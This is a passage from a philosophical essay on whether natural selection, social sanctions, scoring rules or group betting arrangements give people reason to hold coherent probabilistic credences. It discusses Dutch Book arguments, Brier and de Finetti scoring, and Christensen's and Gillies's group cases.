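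The circle disappears once each option includes the fallback. "A today with C in reserve" is a different option from "A today with B in reserve", and the six plans in the table have a transitive order, from 91.3% down to 72.8%. Veit attributes this diagnosis to a later book in which Okasha argues that the apparent irrationality goes away when one assesses whole strategies instead of single choices.

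Redescribing options can be uninformative, since someone who may do it freely can make any set of choices look transitive. Here the redescription is independently justified, because the fallback changes the animal's chance of survival by almost 20 percentage points. The redescription also explains why a trader couldn't easily money-pump the animal. He would have to let it believe, at every swap, that today's pair of patches would still be available tomorrow, and then take one away.

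*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) reaches a similar result for animals that maximize their rate of food gain. Their choices can be intransitive because an option may soon disappear or a better one may return, and the food available now is evidence of what will be available later.

Real animals don't seem to choose in circles very often. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites an analysis in which violations of transitivity were fairly rare in both humans and animals. When animals do break a consistency rule, the reason may have nothing to do with fitness. In experiments with the nematode worm *C. elegans*, about twice as many worms went to one odour as to another, but the ratio reversed when the experimenters added a third odour that only about 10% of the worms chose. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*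 traces the reversal to how odours interact inside single sensory neurons. The reversal could be an adaptation or a side effect of having very few neurons.

None of this bears directly on probabilism. The animals in the foraging models act on the true chances of food and death, which satisfy the axioms, so a forager can make intransitive choices and still have coherent credences.

### Wrong and coherent, or incoherent and nearly right

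The more serious difficulty for credences is that selection responds to how well an animal's behaviour fits the facts. In the snake and leopard example, an incoherent animal did better than a coherent one. Betting markets allow a more exact comparison because money, like a population, grows by compounding.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe bet repeatedly on whether a machine will show a red light. The true chance is 0.7. In every round, each of them divides all their money between red and not red in proportion to their credences. Those who backed the right result then share the pool in proportion to their winning stakes.

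| Bettor | Credence in red | Credence in not red | Share staked on red | Share staked on not red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.636 | 0.364 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chloe | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Only Ana is incoherent. Her wealth relative to Ben's is multiplied by 0.636 ÷ 0.5 = 1.27 when the light is red and by 0.364 ÷ 0.5 = 0.73 when it isn't. After 100 rounds with 70 red lights, her wealth relative to Ben's will be about 1,500 times its starting value.

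Chloe does better than both of them. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares that a bettor stakes on red and not red, the bettor falls behind Chloe at an average logarithmic rate of

0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ s₁) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ s₂)

per round. This is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and it is zero only when the stakes match the true chances. It comes to 0.009 for Ana and 0.082 for Ben, so Ana loses ground to Chloe by about 0.9% a round and Ben by about 8%.

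However, Ana's *stakes* are coherent. She can't stake more than all her money, so her two shares must add up to 1, and she bets exactly like someone with credences of 7/11 and 4/11. The market reacts only to her stakes. If she instead bought unit bets at whatever price matched her credences, a bookie could charge her 1.10 for a pair of bets that pays 1.

Economists have asked more generally who survives in markets like this. Lawrence Blume and David Easley (1992) studied investors who all save the same share of their wealth, and found that those who divide their investments according to the true probabilities drive out those who don't. An investor whose attitude to risk makes her divide her money badly can lose to one with less accurate credences, even if her own are accurate. In Alvaro Sandroni's (2000) model, traders choose how much to save and can insure against every possible event. Attitudes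 to risk then don't affect who survives in the long run, and among equally patient traders, those who make the most accurate predictions survive. Blume and Easley later showed that this result can fail when traders can't insure against some events.

The traders in Sandroni's model all start with probabilistic beliefs, so the competition is between coherent people who disagree about the facts, and most of them lose. These results therefore don't show that the market enforces coherence.

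The difference can matter a great deal outside markets. Arkes and colleagues compare a coherent person, who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does, with an incoherent person, who is 99.9% sure that it does and 1% sure that it does not. They cite an estimate that beliefs like the coherent person's, held by Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa, caused some 330,000 deaths by delaying treatment. The incoherent person's beliefs would have led the government to provide the drugs.

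### The cost of becoming coherent

A defender of coherence can reply that Ana would be more accurate, whether or not the light is red, if she moved her credences from 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.65 and 0.35. If the light is red, the sum of her squared errors falls from 0.25 to 0.245, and if it isn't, from 0.85 to 0.845. Any incoherent credences can be improved in this way, on a range of plausible measures of accuracy. So if selection favours accuracy, it might seem bound to favour coherence too, if only weakly.

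In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but points out that it compares finished sets of credences and ignores how a person arrives at them. People and animals have limited time and memory, so they rely on procedures. The procedure that gives more accurate answers may also produce more contradictions.

One of his examples is judging which of two cities is larger. A well-known shortcut, "take the best", checks clues, such as whether the city has an airport, from most to least reliable and stops at the first one that favours one city. This is quick and often accurate, but that single clue decides the answer, however many others point the opposite way. A more careful rule keeps going until one city is two clues ahead. Suppose three cities score as follows, with a higher score suggesting a larger city.

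| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Under the careful rule, A beats B after five clues and B beats C after four. But C beats A after only two, before the person has looked at the three clues that favour A. The person now believes that A is larger than B and B larger than C, but also that C is larger than A. These beliefs can't all be true, so anyone who is certain of all three is open to a Dutch Book. "Take the best" would have avoided the contradiction by ranking C first, then B, then A, which is the reverse of the order you get by counting all five clues.

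Thorstad argues that the careful rule is likely to gain some accuracy, because the further it goes down the list, the more it resembles counting every clue, which in many settings predicts about as well as more elaborate statistics. He doesn't measure the gain. The person could also escape the contradiction by always counting every clue, but that takes time and may be impossible with a long list.

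In another of his examples, someone shops for their aunt Edna. They think hard about which cereal she would like, then rely on that judgment each week until something prompts them to reconsider. By then the box has shrunk and the price has risen, and they change their mind about what Edna would prefer, although they have learned nothing since the week before and don't believe her tastes have changed. Someone who used one crude rule every week would never contradict themselves like this, but might keep buying the wrong cereal.

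These are arguments about what people should do, but they bear on selection because offspring can inherit procedures. If the careful rule finds more food than the crude one, it can spread along with its contradictions. Thorstad suggests that this may be why humans are often less coherent than other animals, and why nobody has credibly documented incoherence in plants. On this view, more complex ways of thinking are more accurate but create more opportunities to be inconsistent. The worm *C. elegans* is a difficult case for this view, since it has only about 300 neurons and still breaks a rule of consistent choice.

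The studies of coherence and accuracy in people disagreed with one another and don't settle how often the tradeoff arises. Thorstad claims only that it arises often, and that in some situations the simplest methods are also the most accurate.

### From "was selected" to "ought"

Even if selection had always favoured coherence, a person could reasonably ask why that matters to them. People don't generally decide how to live by asking what spread their ancestors' genes. For example, a strong taste for sugar probably helped their ancestors survive, but people don't think this obliges them to eat more sugar.

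Okasha asks whether evolutionary optimality requires Bayesian updating, and treats this as a separate question from whether rationality requires it. Veit takes up the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik's distinction between three uses of the word "rational". Philosophers and psychologists usually mean that someone reasons well, economists mean that their choices are consistent, and biologists mean that their behaviour maximizes fitness. Veit thinks these are different things and that looking for one true account of them all is a mistake. If he is right, showing that a way of thinking is rational in the biologist's sense doesn't establish that it is rational in the philosopher's.

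The best reply uses natural selection as a source of evidence and doesn't depend on anyone caring about genes. People's ancestors left descendants partly by finding food, avoiding injury and keeping their children alive, and people still want to do these things. If those who reasoned coherently did better at them over many generations and in many environments, then coherence probably helps people get what they want. Price and Jones offer some support for this, arguing that no organism can aim at fitness directly, because fitness is determined over more than a lifetime, so organisms pursue more immediate goals such as satisfying hunger and feeling secure. People can recognize these goals as their own.

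This reply closes part of the gap, because a person who wants to avoid snakes has a reason to be interested in how successful snake-avoiders think.

The argument from natural selection has a problem when what is good for a type differs from what is good for its members. In the example of good and bad years, an animal that wanted as many offspring as possible and could choose its own type should choose Y, which gives it 2.25 offspring on average, whereas X gives it only 2. Yet selection favours a type whose young are mostly X. An animal that copied the type that had spread would have fewer offspring on average than if it chose Y, for the sake of a growth rate it had no reason to care about.

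If survival through many generations counts in favour of a way of thinking, it also counts in favour of the shortcuts that people inherited, including those that lead them to violate the axioms by rating "A and B" as more likely than A. A defender of the axioms could say that these shortcuts survived only because they took little effort, or because the mistakes rarely mattered. That is plausible, but the defender would then be judging the shortcuts by a standard other than selection, and the appeal to selection was supposed to provide the standard.

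Suppose, though, that the evidence clearly favoured coherence. A person's reason to be coherent would then be that it helps them get food, safety or whatever else they want, and that reason would be just as good if they had learned of the benefit from an experiment last week. Natural selection would provide evidence that incoherence is harmful to them, but would not be the source of the harm. The only penalty that selection itself imposes is fewer descendants. Someone who decides to have no children incurs that penalty in full, whatever their credences, and may have excellent reasons for the decision.

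## Could a community enforce coherence?

A community can penalize someone right away, while natural selection penalizes people only through their descendants. On a social reading of the Dutch Book argument, people share rules for forming beliefs, and they criticize, distrust or avoid anyone who breaks them. If coherence is one of those rules, each member has a reason to be coherent even if nobody offers them a bet.

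### What shared rules are for

In *Reverse Engineering Epistemic Evaluations*, Dogramaci (2012) asks why people call one another's beliefs irrational. They may do so because they want true beliefs and hope to discourage habits that lead to false ones, but they also criticize beliefs they know to be reliable. For example, the philosopher Laurence BonJour (1980) imagined Norman, who is clairvoyant without knowing it. Norman's hunches are nearly always right, but many readers still feel he is irrational to believe them.

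Dogramaci answers that people who call a belief irrational are criticizing the rule behind it. A gambler who thinks his bad luck is due to turn hasn't answered the criticism if he drops that belief today but forms it again during his next losing streak. Criticism is unpleasant, so it pushes people towards the rules their critics follow. Once two people follow the same rules, each can trust the other's conclusions without having seen the evidence. Norman's hunches lack this advantage, because someone would have to check many of them before anyone could rely on him.

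Allan Gibbard had already proposed in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that evaluation helps people coordinate, though he applied the idea mainly to actions and feelings. He thought that discussion of what people ought to do tends towards consensus, because people influence one another and respond to demands for consistency.

Graham, in *Epistemic Normativity and Social Norms*, argues that some rules about belief are social norms in the social scientist's sense. A rule is a social norm if people generally follow it, approve of following it and disapprove of breaking it, and if they follow it partly because of this approval and disapproval. Graham's main example is the rule that people should give others true and relevant information. Nobody can do that reliably without believing things on good evidence, so this rule leads to a second one, that people should base their beliefs on good evidence.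 The second rule applies even to trivial subjects, because people don't know in advance what others will ask them.

Henderson (2020), in *Are Epistemic Norms Fundamentally Social Norms?*, says such rules have two supports, which he compares to the two sides of an arch. The rules help individuals find the truth, and they help the community build a common stock of true beliefs. Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, use collective goals to explain why breaking a rule of inquiry seems wrong even when it would benefit the person who breaks it.

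The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki put more weight on prediction. In their view, people work out what others think and also train one another to think and act in ways that are easy to work out. If a woman says the shop is shut and then sets off for it with a shopping bag, others will ask her to explain herself. After enough of these questions, people learn to act as others would expect from what they say.

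### Do the rules include the probability axioms?

None of these accounts contains an argument for the probability axioms. Dogramaci mentions inductive, statistical and deductive rules in general, and *Communist Conventions for Deductive Reasoning* (Dogramaci 2013) extends the account to deduction. Graham writes about evidence and honesty. Dogramaci and Horowitz describe a rule more abstractly, as a function from all of a person's evidence to all of their opinions. Such a function could always produce coherent credences, but it doesn't have to.

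An argument is easy to supply, though. Suppose a surgeon has a credence of 0.6 that an operation will succeed and 0.5 that it will fail. The patient asks about the chance of success and hears 60%, while her husband asks about the chance of failure and hears 50%. If the operation is worth having only when the chance of success is above 55%, she should agree to it and he should object. People who act on one another's numbers therefore have some reason to want those numbers to be coherent.

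A community could also communicate using a different convention. Suppose its members are cautious and reduce their confidence in everything uncertain by a fifth. They give 0.4 to heads and 0.4 to tails but 1 to "heads or tails", which breaks the third axiom. A listener who knows the custom can still divide by 0.8 and learn as much as from a coherent speaker. A defender of the axioms could say that these people have coherent credences and only report them on an odd scale, which is plausible if they will pay 0.50 for a bet on heads. If they would instead either buy or sell that bet at 0.40, they are open to a Dutch Book, but then the complaint against them depends on a bookie again.

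Dogramaci welcomes this sort of conclusion. He thinks many other sets of rules, some very alien, would be as reliable as the existing ones and support testimony equally well, so which set a community promotes is an arbitrary convention.

Testimony can also create incoherence. Dogramaci mentions the 2008 Democratic presidential primary, in which early polls favoured Hillary Clinton and later ones favoured Barack Obama. Suppose one informant has seen only the early polls and gives Clinton a probability of 0.7 of winning, while another has seen only the later polls and gives Obama 0.7. Both may be coherent and follow the same rules. But a listener who trusts both informants will have credences that add up to 1.4 in two outcomes that can't both happen. To avoid this, the listener needs to know something about the informants' evidence as well as their conclusions.

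Coherence also has trouble meeting the first condition in Graham's definition, that people generally follow the rule. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's players picked the less likely sequence of dice rolls. Graham distinguishes social norms from social standards, such as regular exercise, which people widely recommend and often neglect. The full set of axioms looks more like a social standard, though the simplest cases of coherence may count as norms. Most people who say there is a 70% chance of rain, for example, would presumably accept that there is a 30% chance of a dry day.

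### When a sanction works

For someone who cares only about the consequences, a sanction is a sufficient reason to keep a rule if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

Unlike a thief, who gains goods, an incoherent person mostly saves the time it would take to check their beliefs, which can be considerable. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone who knows 150 people and has 20 beliefs about each of them. Comparing every belief with every other takes 4,498,500 comparisons. At one second each, this would fill about 156 eight-hour days, not the more than six years they claim, but that is still a long time to spend avoiding mild disapproval. Comparing beliefs in pairs would also miss any contradiction that involves three beliefs at once, like the one about Carl and Dina.

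Credences are hard to police because they are private and people rarely state them as numbers. Someone who says that rain is likely but that it may well stay dry hasn't revealed any incoherence. Suppose Ravi could make his credences about next month's sales coherent with ten minutes' work, and would give up an hour to avoid looking foolish. The threat of criticism is enough to justify the work only if the chance that someone will notice is above 1 in 6. To notice, a colleague has to hear several related credences as numbers, remember them and do the sum. If the chance of that is 1 in 200, Ravi would have to be willing to give up more than about 33 hours to avoid the embarrassment.

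People notice broken rules when they stand to lose by them. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment by Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug on the rule that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. Participants saw one side of four cards, each representing an employee, with a fact about weekend work on one side and a fact about days off on the other. They had to say which cards they would turn over to check whether anyone had broken the rule. Of those who took the role of an employee, 75% chose "worked on the weekend" and "did not get a day off", which is the logically correct answer. Most of those who took the role of the employer chose "did not work on the weekend" and "did get a day off". Those cards can't reveal a violation of the rule as stated, but they can reveal an employee who took a day off without working the weekend. Both groups were looking for cheats,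 but someone whose degrees of belief are incoherent usually isn't cheating anyone.

Incoherence does sometimes harm other people. Arkes and colleagues also report a study in which 27 legal professionals and 127 law students judged rape cases that depended on DNA evidence. When the files gave the reliability of the DNA test as conditional probabilities, 45% of the professionals found the defendant guilty. When the files gave the same information as numbers of people, such as how many in every 100,000 would match by chance, 32% did. A legal system that promises equal treatment has good reason to care about this difference, but it can fix the problem by making all expert witnesses use the same format, without penalizing jurors for incoherence.

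Graham points out that people also internalize rules, and feel guilty or ashamed when they break one even if nobody else knows. This greatly raises the chance of detection, because people can catch their own violations. But they still have to notice the contradiction, and many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants corrected theirs only after someone had pointed it out.

### Who pays for punishing?

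Criticizing people takes time and can make enemies. Suppose someone spends 30 minutes checking a colleague's figures and raising the matter, and the better figures then save five minutes for each of twenty people, including the critic. The group saves 100 minutes for 30 minutes of work, but the critic ends up 25 minutes worse off, so everyone would prefer somebody else to do it.

Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe this problem for punishment in general. People who punish rule-breakers provide a public good, so those who keep the rule but never punish can free-ride on them. Their solution relies on a weak tendency to copy the majority, which can keep punishment going once it is common.

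*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) relies on the fact that punishers lose very little when hardly anyone breaks the rule. In the simulations in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015), punishers can let some violations pass, so they lose much less by enforcing the rule. Scientific American describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which group members punish collectively, and each loses less as more join in. Gossip and shunning count as punishment.

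These models concern people who don't do their share of joint work, and they apply only partly to credences. Punishment takes little effort in the 2003 model because violations become rare. But if almost everyone is incoherent about something, a community that punished every case would never be able to stop punishing.

Distrust gets round the problem of who pays, because it can benefit the person who does the distrusting. A colleague who stops asking Ravi for forecasts avoids bad advice and makes no sacrifice for the group. But this makes sense only if incoherent people really do give worse advice, and the studies of coherence and accuracy disagreed about that. (The economist Robin Hanson's idea that people display consistency as a signal of their ability faces the same question.)

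### A forecasting body that penalizes incoherence

An institution that scores probability forecasts can overcome most of these difficulties. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a new way to rate weather forecasters, who had been adjusting their forecasts to suit the rating system. John Norton recounts in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* that if a system counted only temperatures that were exactly right, forecasters did best to report the most probable temperature. If it used the average size of their errors, they did best to report the median. Brier instead asked them for the probability of an event and penalized each forecast by the square of its distance from 1 if the event happened, and from 0 if it didn't.

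Suppose a forecasting body asks separately for the chance of rain and the chance of no rain, and adds up the two penalties. (Brier himself took it for granted that a forecaster's numbers would add up to 1.) One forecaster reports 0.6 and 0.5. If it rains, the penalty is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41.

| Forecasts | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 rain, 0.5 no rain | 0.41 | 0.61 |
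| 0.55 rain, 0.45 no rain | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The coherent forecasts do better by 0.005 in both cases, the same improvement that Ana could have made by adjusting her credences. A pair of forecasts can be drawn as a point on a square, with the forecast for rain along the bottom and the forecast for no rain up the side. The perfect forecast is the bottom right corner, (1, 0), if it rains, and the top left corner, (0, 1), if it doesn't. The penalty is the squared distance to whichever corner is right. Coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between those corners, so a forecaster who moves from (0.6, 0.5) to the nearest point on the line, (0.55, 0.45), gets closer to both corners. By Pythagoras's theorem, the penalty falls by the square of the distance moved, 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

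This body has no trouble with detection because the forecasts are recorded as numbers, so no colleague has to raise an awkward subject. The body scores each forecast separately, and incoherence raises the total above what some coherent set of forecasts would have scored. Nobody has to find the contradiction, which a bookie might be unable to do when many propositions are involved.

The penalty for incoherence is small, though. As in the earlier model of preparing for rain or dry weather, people can lose far more by being wrong, so the forecasting body mainly punishes them for that. It also covers only people who agree to take part and questions that somebody will be able to answer.

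### Why de Finetti came to prefer scores

De Finetti later replaced the bookie with a score of this kind, so that the forecaster has no opponent to outguess. According to Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti worried that a bettor and a bookie are playing a game against each other, in which either may take advantage of the other's ignorance or lack of skill. This can give the bettor a reason, like Maria's, to name prices that differ from their credences.

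De Finetti's penalty for a set of forecasts is

L = Σᵢ ((Eᵢ − dᵢ) ÷ kᵢ)².

Here dᵢ is the forecast for event i, and Eᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The constants kᵢ, fixed in advance, set how much each forecast counts. De Finetti meant them to keep the sums of money in a range where losing twice as much is twice as bad.

With this penalty, a coherent person does best to be honest. Leave out the constant, and suppose someone has a credence of p in an event and reports d. By their own credences, the expected penalty is

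p(1 − d)² + (1 − p)d² = (d − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero when d = p. De Finetti imagined paying a geologist according to the score for an opinion on where to drill for oil. This gives the geologist a reason to state exactly how confident he is.

Berkovitz emphasizes that de Finetti allowed probabilities only for events that someone could verify. If nobody can find out whether an event happened, the penalty for any forecast about it is zero, and incoherent forecasts do no worse than coherent ones. So replacing bets with scores removes the scheming opponent, but it doesn't solve the problem of bets that nobody can settle.

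### Sanctions can support almost any rule

The forecasting body enforces coherence because it adds up squared errors. If it added up the plain errors instead, the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 would score 0.9 if it rained and 1.1 if it didn't, and so would the forecasts of 0.55 and 0.45.

With three possible outcomes, this formula can even give an incoherent forecast the better score. A forecaster who gives 1/3 to each of rain, snow and dry weather is off by 2/3 on the one that happens and by 1/3 on each of the others, a total of 4/3. A forecaster who gives 0 to all three is off by a total of only 1, whichever happens. Norton reports that even changing the power from 2 to 2.01 invalidates the general proof that coherent forecasts always do better. He concludes that people who use such scores to justify the probability axioms have assumed the axioms in choosing the score.

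A forecasting body does have a reason not to score forecasts by absolute error. Under that formula, a coherent forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain gets the best expected score by reporting 1, so the body wouldn't learn the forecaster's actual credence. Squared error avoids this by rewarding coherent forecasters for reporting honestly. But that advantage assumes the forecasters are already coherent, so it doesn't explain why anyone should be.

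In "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups" (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed more generally that punishment can stabilize almost any behaviour, provided people also punish those who fail to punish. Suppose a village requires everyone's credences in rain and no rain to add up to 1.1. Each villager loses 1 by following the custom, through effort or bad decisions, but would lose 5 as a penalty for breaking it. Becoming coherent would therefore leave a villager worse off by 4. A villager who stops punishing others also loses 5, so the custom can last indefinitely even though it benefits nobody.

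Real communities do punish people for odd reasons. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* discusses people who pay to punish those who give a lot to the group, which is more common where GDP is lower. So the fact that a community punishes people for breaking a rule is no evidence that the rule is good.

One reply is that useless customs die out, because groups with better rules prosper and others copy them. This may be true, and if coherence makes a group's advice more useful, it could explain how coherence became a rule. But then the usefulness of coherence would give people a reason to be coherent even without punishment. Punishment gives the villagers whose credences must add up to 1.1 the same reason to obey their rule as it gives people to be coherent.

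### Conformity and good manners

A community can also penalize people who are right. In Dogramaci's account, people criticize Norman for using a method that isn't theirs, however accurate it is. Dogramaci suggests telling Norman that his visions are reliable, so that he can treat them as evidence and reason from them in the approved way. This works only once somebody has checked his record, and until then the community discourages its best informant.

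The same can happen with numbers. Suppose an office rates its forecasters by how close they come to the average of their colleagues' forecasts, again using squared error, and the averages are 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain. A forecaster who reports coherent probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gets a penalty of 0.005, while one who reports the incoherent averages gets none. Rating forecasts against the actual weather solves this problem, but a community can do that only for questions whose answers arrive soon enough.

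Social rules can also demand choices that look inconsistent. Arkes and colleagues adapt an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite dinner guest takes nothing when only one apple is left in the fruit basket, but he would have taken an apple if there had been two. Adding a second apple reverses his preference between taking the first and taking nothing, which a standard rule of consistent choice forbids. To follow that rule and still take an apple when there are two, he would have to be rude and take the last one when there is only one.

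Arkes and colleagues observe that the guest may be following a consistent strategy, such as taking the last item only when everyone else has had one. As with the foraging animals, a fuller description of the options removes the inconsistency, since taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking beyond them, for example to the person's aims or values. A community that wanted to punish inconsistency would therefore have to understand people's reasons as well as compare their choices.

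The guest breaks a rule about preferences, but his credences may be coherent. Manners can also make the probabilities people state incoherent. A kind coach might tell each of three finalists, separately, that she has a 60% chance of winning. Those chances add to 180%, but nobody would conclude that the coach believes them all.

### Appearing coherent

A community can respond only to what people say and do, so its sanctions give them a reason to *appear* coherent. The forecasting body illustrates this exactly. Suppose a forecaster really does have credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and uses them to weigh up the possible penalties for a report of d on rain:

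0.6(1 − d)² + 0.5d².

This is lowest when d = 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.545. By the same reasoning, she should report about 0.455 for no rain. The two reports add up to 1, but neither matches her credence. Norton complains that the score rewards people for lying that their credences are probabilities. She could even have a spreadsheet rescale her numbers before she submits them, and then she would no longer need to think about coherence.

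Appearing coherent without being coherent gets harder with more questions. A forecaster who has to answer hundreds of related questions at short notice can't easily correct each answer separately. It would be simpler to keep one coherent set of numbers and take every answer from it. If she also uses those numbers to decide whether to carry an umbrella, there is little evidence that her real credences are still 0.6 and 0.5. Internalization could have the same effect, since someone who cares about a rule for its own sake no longer distinguishes between following it and seeming to follow it.

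Social pressure may well make some people coherent, but so could Christensen's Thought Police. Dogramaci can answer that ordinary critics, unlike the Thought Police, promote rules that help people reach the truth. But anyone who understood how the rules did that would have a reason to follow them even when nobody was listening, and the critics would only be reminding them of a reason they already had.

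## If a group can be exploited, must its members agree?

A community might also enforce coherence to stop outsiders from making it poorer by taking its members' money. But an outsider could still do this if every member were coherent. Suppose Nora has credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain, while her husband Felix has credences of 0.4 and 0.6, so both are coherent. A bookie sells Nora a bet that pays 1 if it rains for 0.70, and buys the same bet from Felix for 0.40. Together, the couple loses 0.30 whether or not it rains.

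| What happens | Nora | Felix | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +0.30 | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| No rain | −0.70 | +0.40 | −0.30 |

The bookie keeps 0.30 whether or not it rains. With the same number of bets, he could take only 0.10 from the incoherent person whose credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain.

### Christensen's couple

David Christensen used a couple like this in "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs" (1991), and Easwaran and Stern quote his example in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. Christensen puts the chance of rain at 25% and his wife puts it at 50%, and a bookie who bets with each of them makes a certain profit of $1. Christensen thinks it obvious that a husband and wife may disagree about the weather. So a bookie's ability to exploit them as a pair doesn't show that either of them is irrational.

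His target was the Dutch Book argument for rules about how credences should change over time. Easwaran and Stern illustrate that argument with a Mars rover. Someone is 40% confident that the rover will launch and 30% confident that it will land on Mars, which it can't do without launching. If they learn that it has launched, conditionalization requires them to become 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 75% confident of a landing. Suppose they would become only 50% confident instead. A bookie who knows this makes three trades with them before the launch date:

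- He buys from them, for $30, a bet that pays $75 if the rover launches.
- He sells them, for $30, a bet that pays $100 if it lands.
- He sells them, for $10, a bet that pays $25 if it launches.

If the rover launches, he then pays them $50 for a bet that pays $100 if the rover lands. They find every trade fair when they make it, but they lose $10 overall whether the rover stays on the ground, crashes or lands.

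The same trades produce a loss if a second person takes over after the launch. Someone with the original credences makes the first three, and a friend who is 50% confident of a landing makes the last. Together they lose $10. Christensen argued that if the friends have done nothing wrong, the loss doesn't show that the single person who changes their mind has done anything wrong either.

Some changes of mind look just as innocent. Ryan Miller's *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (2022) recounts William Talbott's example of a person who remembers today's breakfast but expects to have forgotten it in a year. A bookie could sell this person a bet that it was porridge for 0.99 today and buy it back next year for 0.30, though forgetting a breakfast is hardly irrational.

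Christensen didn't extend his objection to credences held at a single moment. Those credences belong to one set of beliefs, which approves all the bets, whereas Nora and Felix each think the other's bet is a bad one. Christensen built on this difference in his 1996 paper. But the difference is in what the bettors believe. The bookie's profit is just as certain in both cases, so it can't be what makes only one case irrational.

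### Gillies and the common purse

Donald Gillies drew the opposite conclusion in 1991, that a group is protected from a bookie only if its members share a betting quotient. If two members have quotients p and q for the same event, and p is higher, the bookie can sell a bet to the first, buy it from the second and keep p − q. Gillies called a quotient that the group agrees on its *intersubjective* probability, and he thought this was the right kind of probability for measuring how well evidence supports a scientific theory.

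His argument requires the members to have a common interest and to exchange information so that they can reach agreement. The common interest matters because the loss of 0.30 is the sum of Nora's and Felix's results. A joint account would be certain to lose that amount, but neither of them is certain to lose money if they keep separate accounts.

The shared interest needn't be money. Easwaran and Stern imagine Christensen and his wife shopping for that evening's dinner. She expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while he expects rain and buys a roast to eat by the fire. They have paid for two dinners but can eat only one, and would have saved money by talking in the shop.

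Rowbottom (2013), in *Group level interpretations of probability*, sides with Gillies and mentions talking to his wife before investing a significant sum from their joint account. But such a conversation doesn't have to change anyone's opinion. Nora can remain 70% confident of rain as long as she and Felix agree to trade at 0.55, or agree that only one of them will bet. Rowbottom himself defines a group's degree of belief as an agreed betting quotient, not as a belief that the members share.

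Easwaran and Stern reply that partners can't plan for every choice each will later face alone, so they need a general rate for trading possible gains against possible losses, which a credence supplies. This gives the couple a good reason to have a joint number, but it doesn't give either partner a reason to adopt it as their own credence. Similarly, an incoherent person who is forced to bet has a reason to post coherent quotients while keeping the same credences.

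The way the couple choose their joint credence can expose them to a Dutch Book again. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak 2014) extends the Dutch Book argument to groups whose members share values but differ in their opinions, and concludes that a group's credences should change by conditionalization. Simple averaging can break this rule. Suppose Nora has a credence of 0.8 that the barometer will fall overnight and 0.64 that it will fall and rain will follow. Felix's credences are 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.5 and 0.37, so if the barometer falls, the couple's joint credence in rain should become 0.37 ÷ 0.5 = 0.74. But after the fall, Nora's own credence in rain is 0.8 and Felix's is 0.5, which average 0.65. A bookie who knows that they always take the average can exploit the gap between 0.74 and 0.65, as he did with the rover.

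Kopec (2017), in *A New Group Dutch Book Argument*, repairs Gillies's argument and asks what else is needed to derive rules for a group of inquirers from it. The resulting rules apply to fewer groups than Gillies intended. Easwaran and Stern's example of two rival fossil hunters may explain why. The hunters disagree about which end of an extinct reptile its head belongs on, and each is 80% confident in his own view. Their combined accuracy would certainly improve if both moved to 50%, but neither cares how accurate his rival is, so neither has a reason to move.

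Allies may also lack a reason to make their beliefs cohere. If a billionaire wants a congressman's party to win but the law forbids him to coordinate with the congressman, he can't be at fault for failing to do so. Easwaran and Stern conclude that the pressure to cohere depends on how far people share aims and how well they can coordinate. They also apply this to one person over time. A man who changes all his values on the road to Damascus may have no more reason to make his beliefs cohere with his earlier ones than the fossil hunters have to make theirs cohere with each other's.

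### Three people in hats

People who share a fund and an aim may still disagree, because they may see different things. *Bets on Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2011) describes three players, Alice, Barbara and Carol, who share a fund and all want to increase it. Each puts on a hat in the dark, and the toss of a fair coin decides whether hers is black or white. When the lights come on, each player sees the other two hats but not her own.

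Let A be "the hats are not all the same colour". This is true in six of the eight equally likely combinations, so in the dark everyone has a credence of 0.75 in A, and a bookie sells the group a unit bet on A at that price. Once the lights are on, at least one player must see two hats of the same colour. For her, A depends only on her own hat, so her credence falls to 0.5. The bookie now offers to buy one bet on A for 0.50. If he is sure to find a seller, he has a guaranteed profit of 0.25 from three people who started with the same beliefs and made no mistakes.

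Bovens and Rabinowicz at first took this for a paradox, then found that it fails. Suppose Alice sees two white hats.

- If her own hat is black, A is true. Barbara and Carol each see one hat of each colour, so they know that A is true and won't sell. If Alice sells, she costs the group 0.50.
- If her own hat is white, A is false, and selling would gain the group 0.50. But Barbara and Carol also see two white hats, so they may sell if she doesn't.

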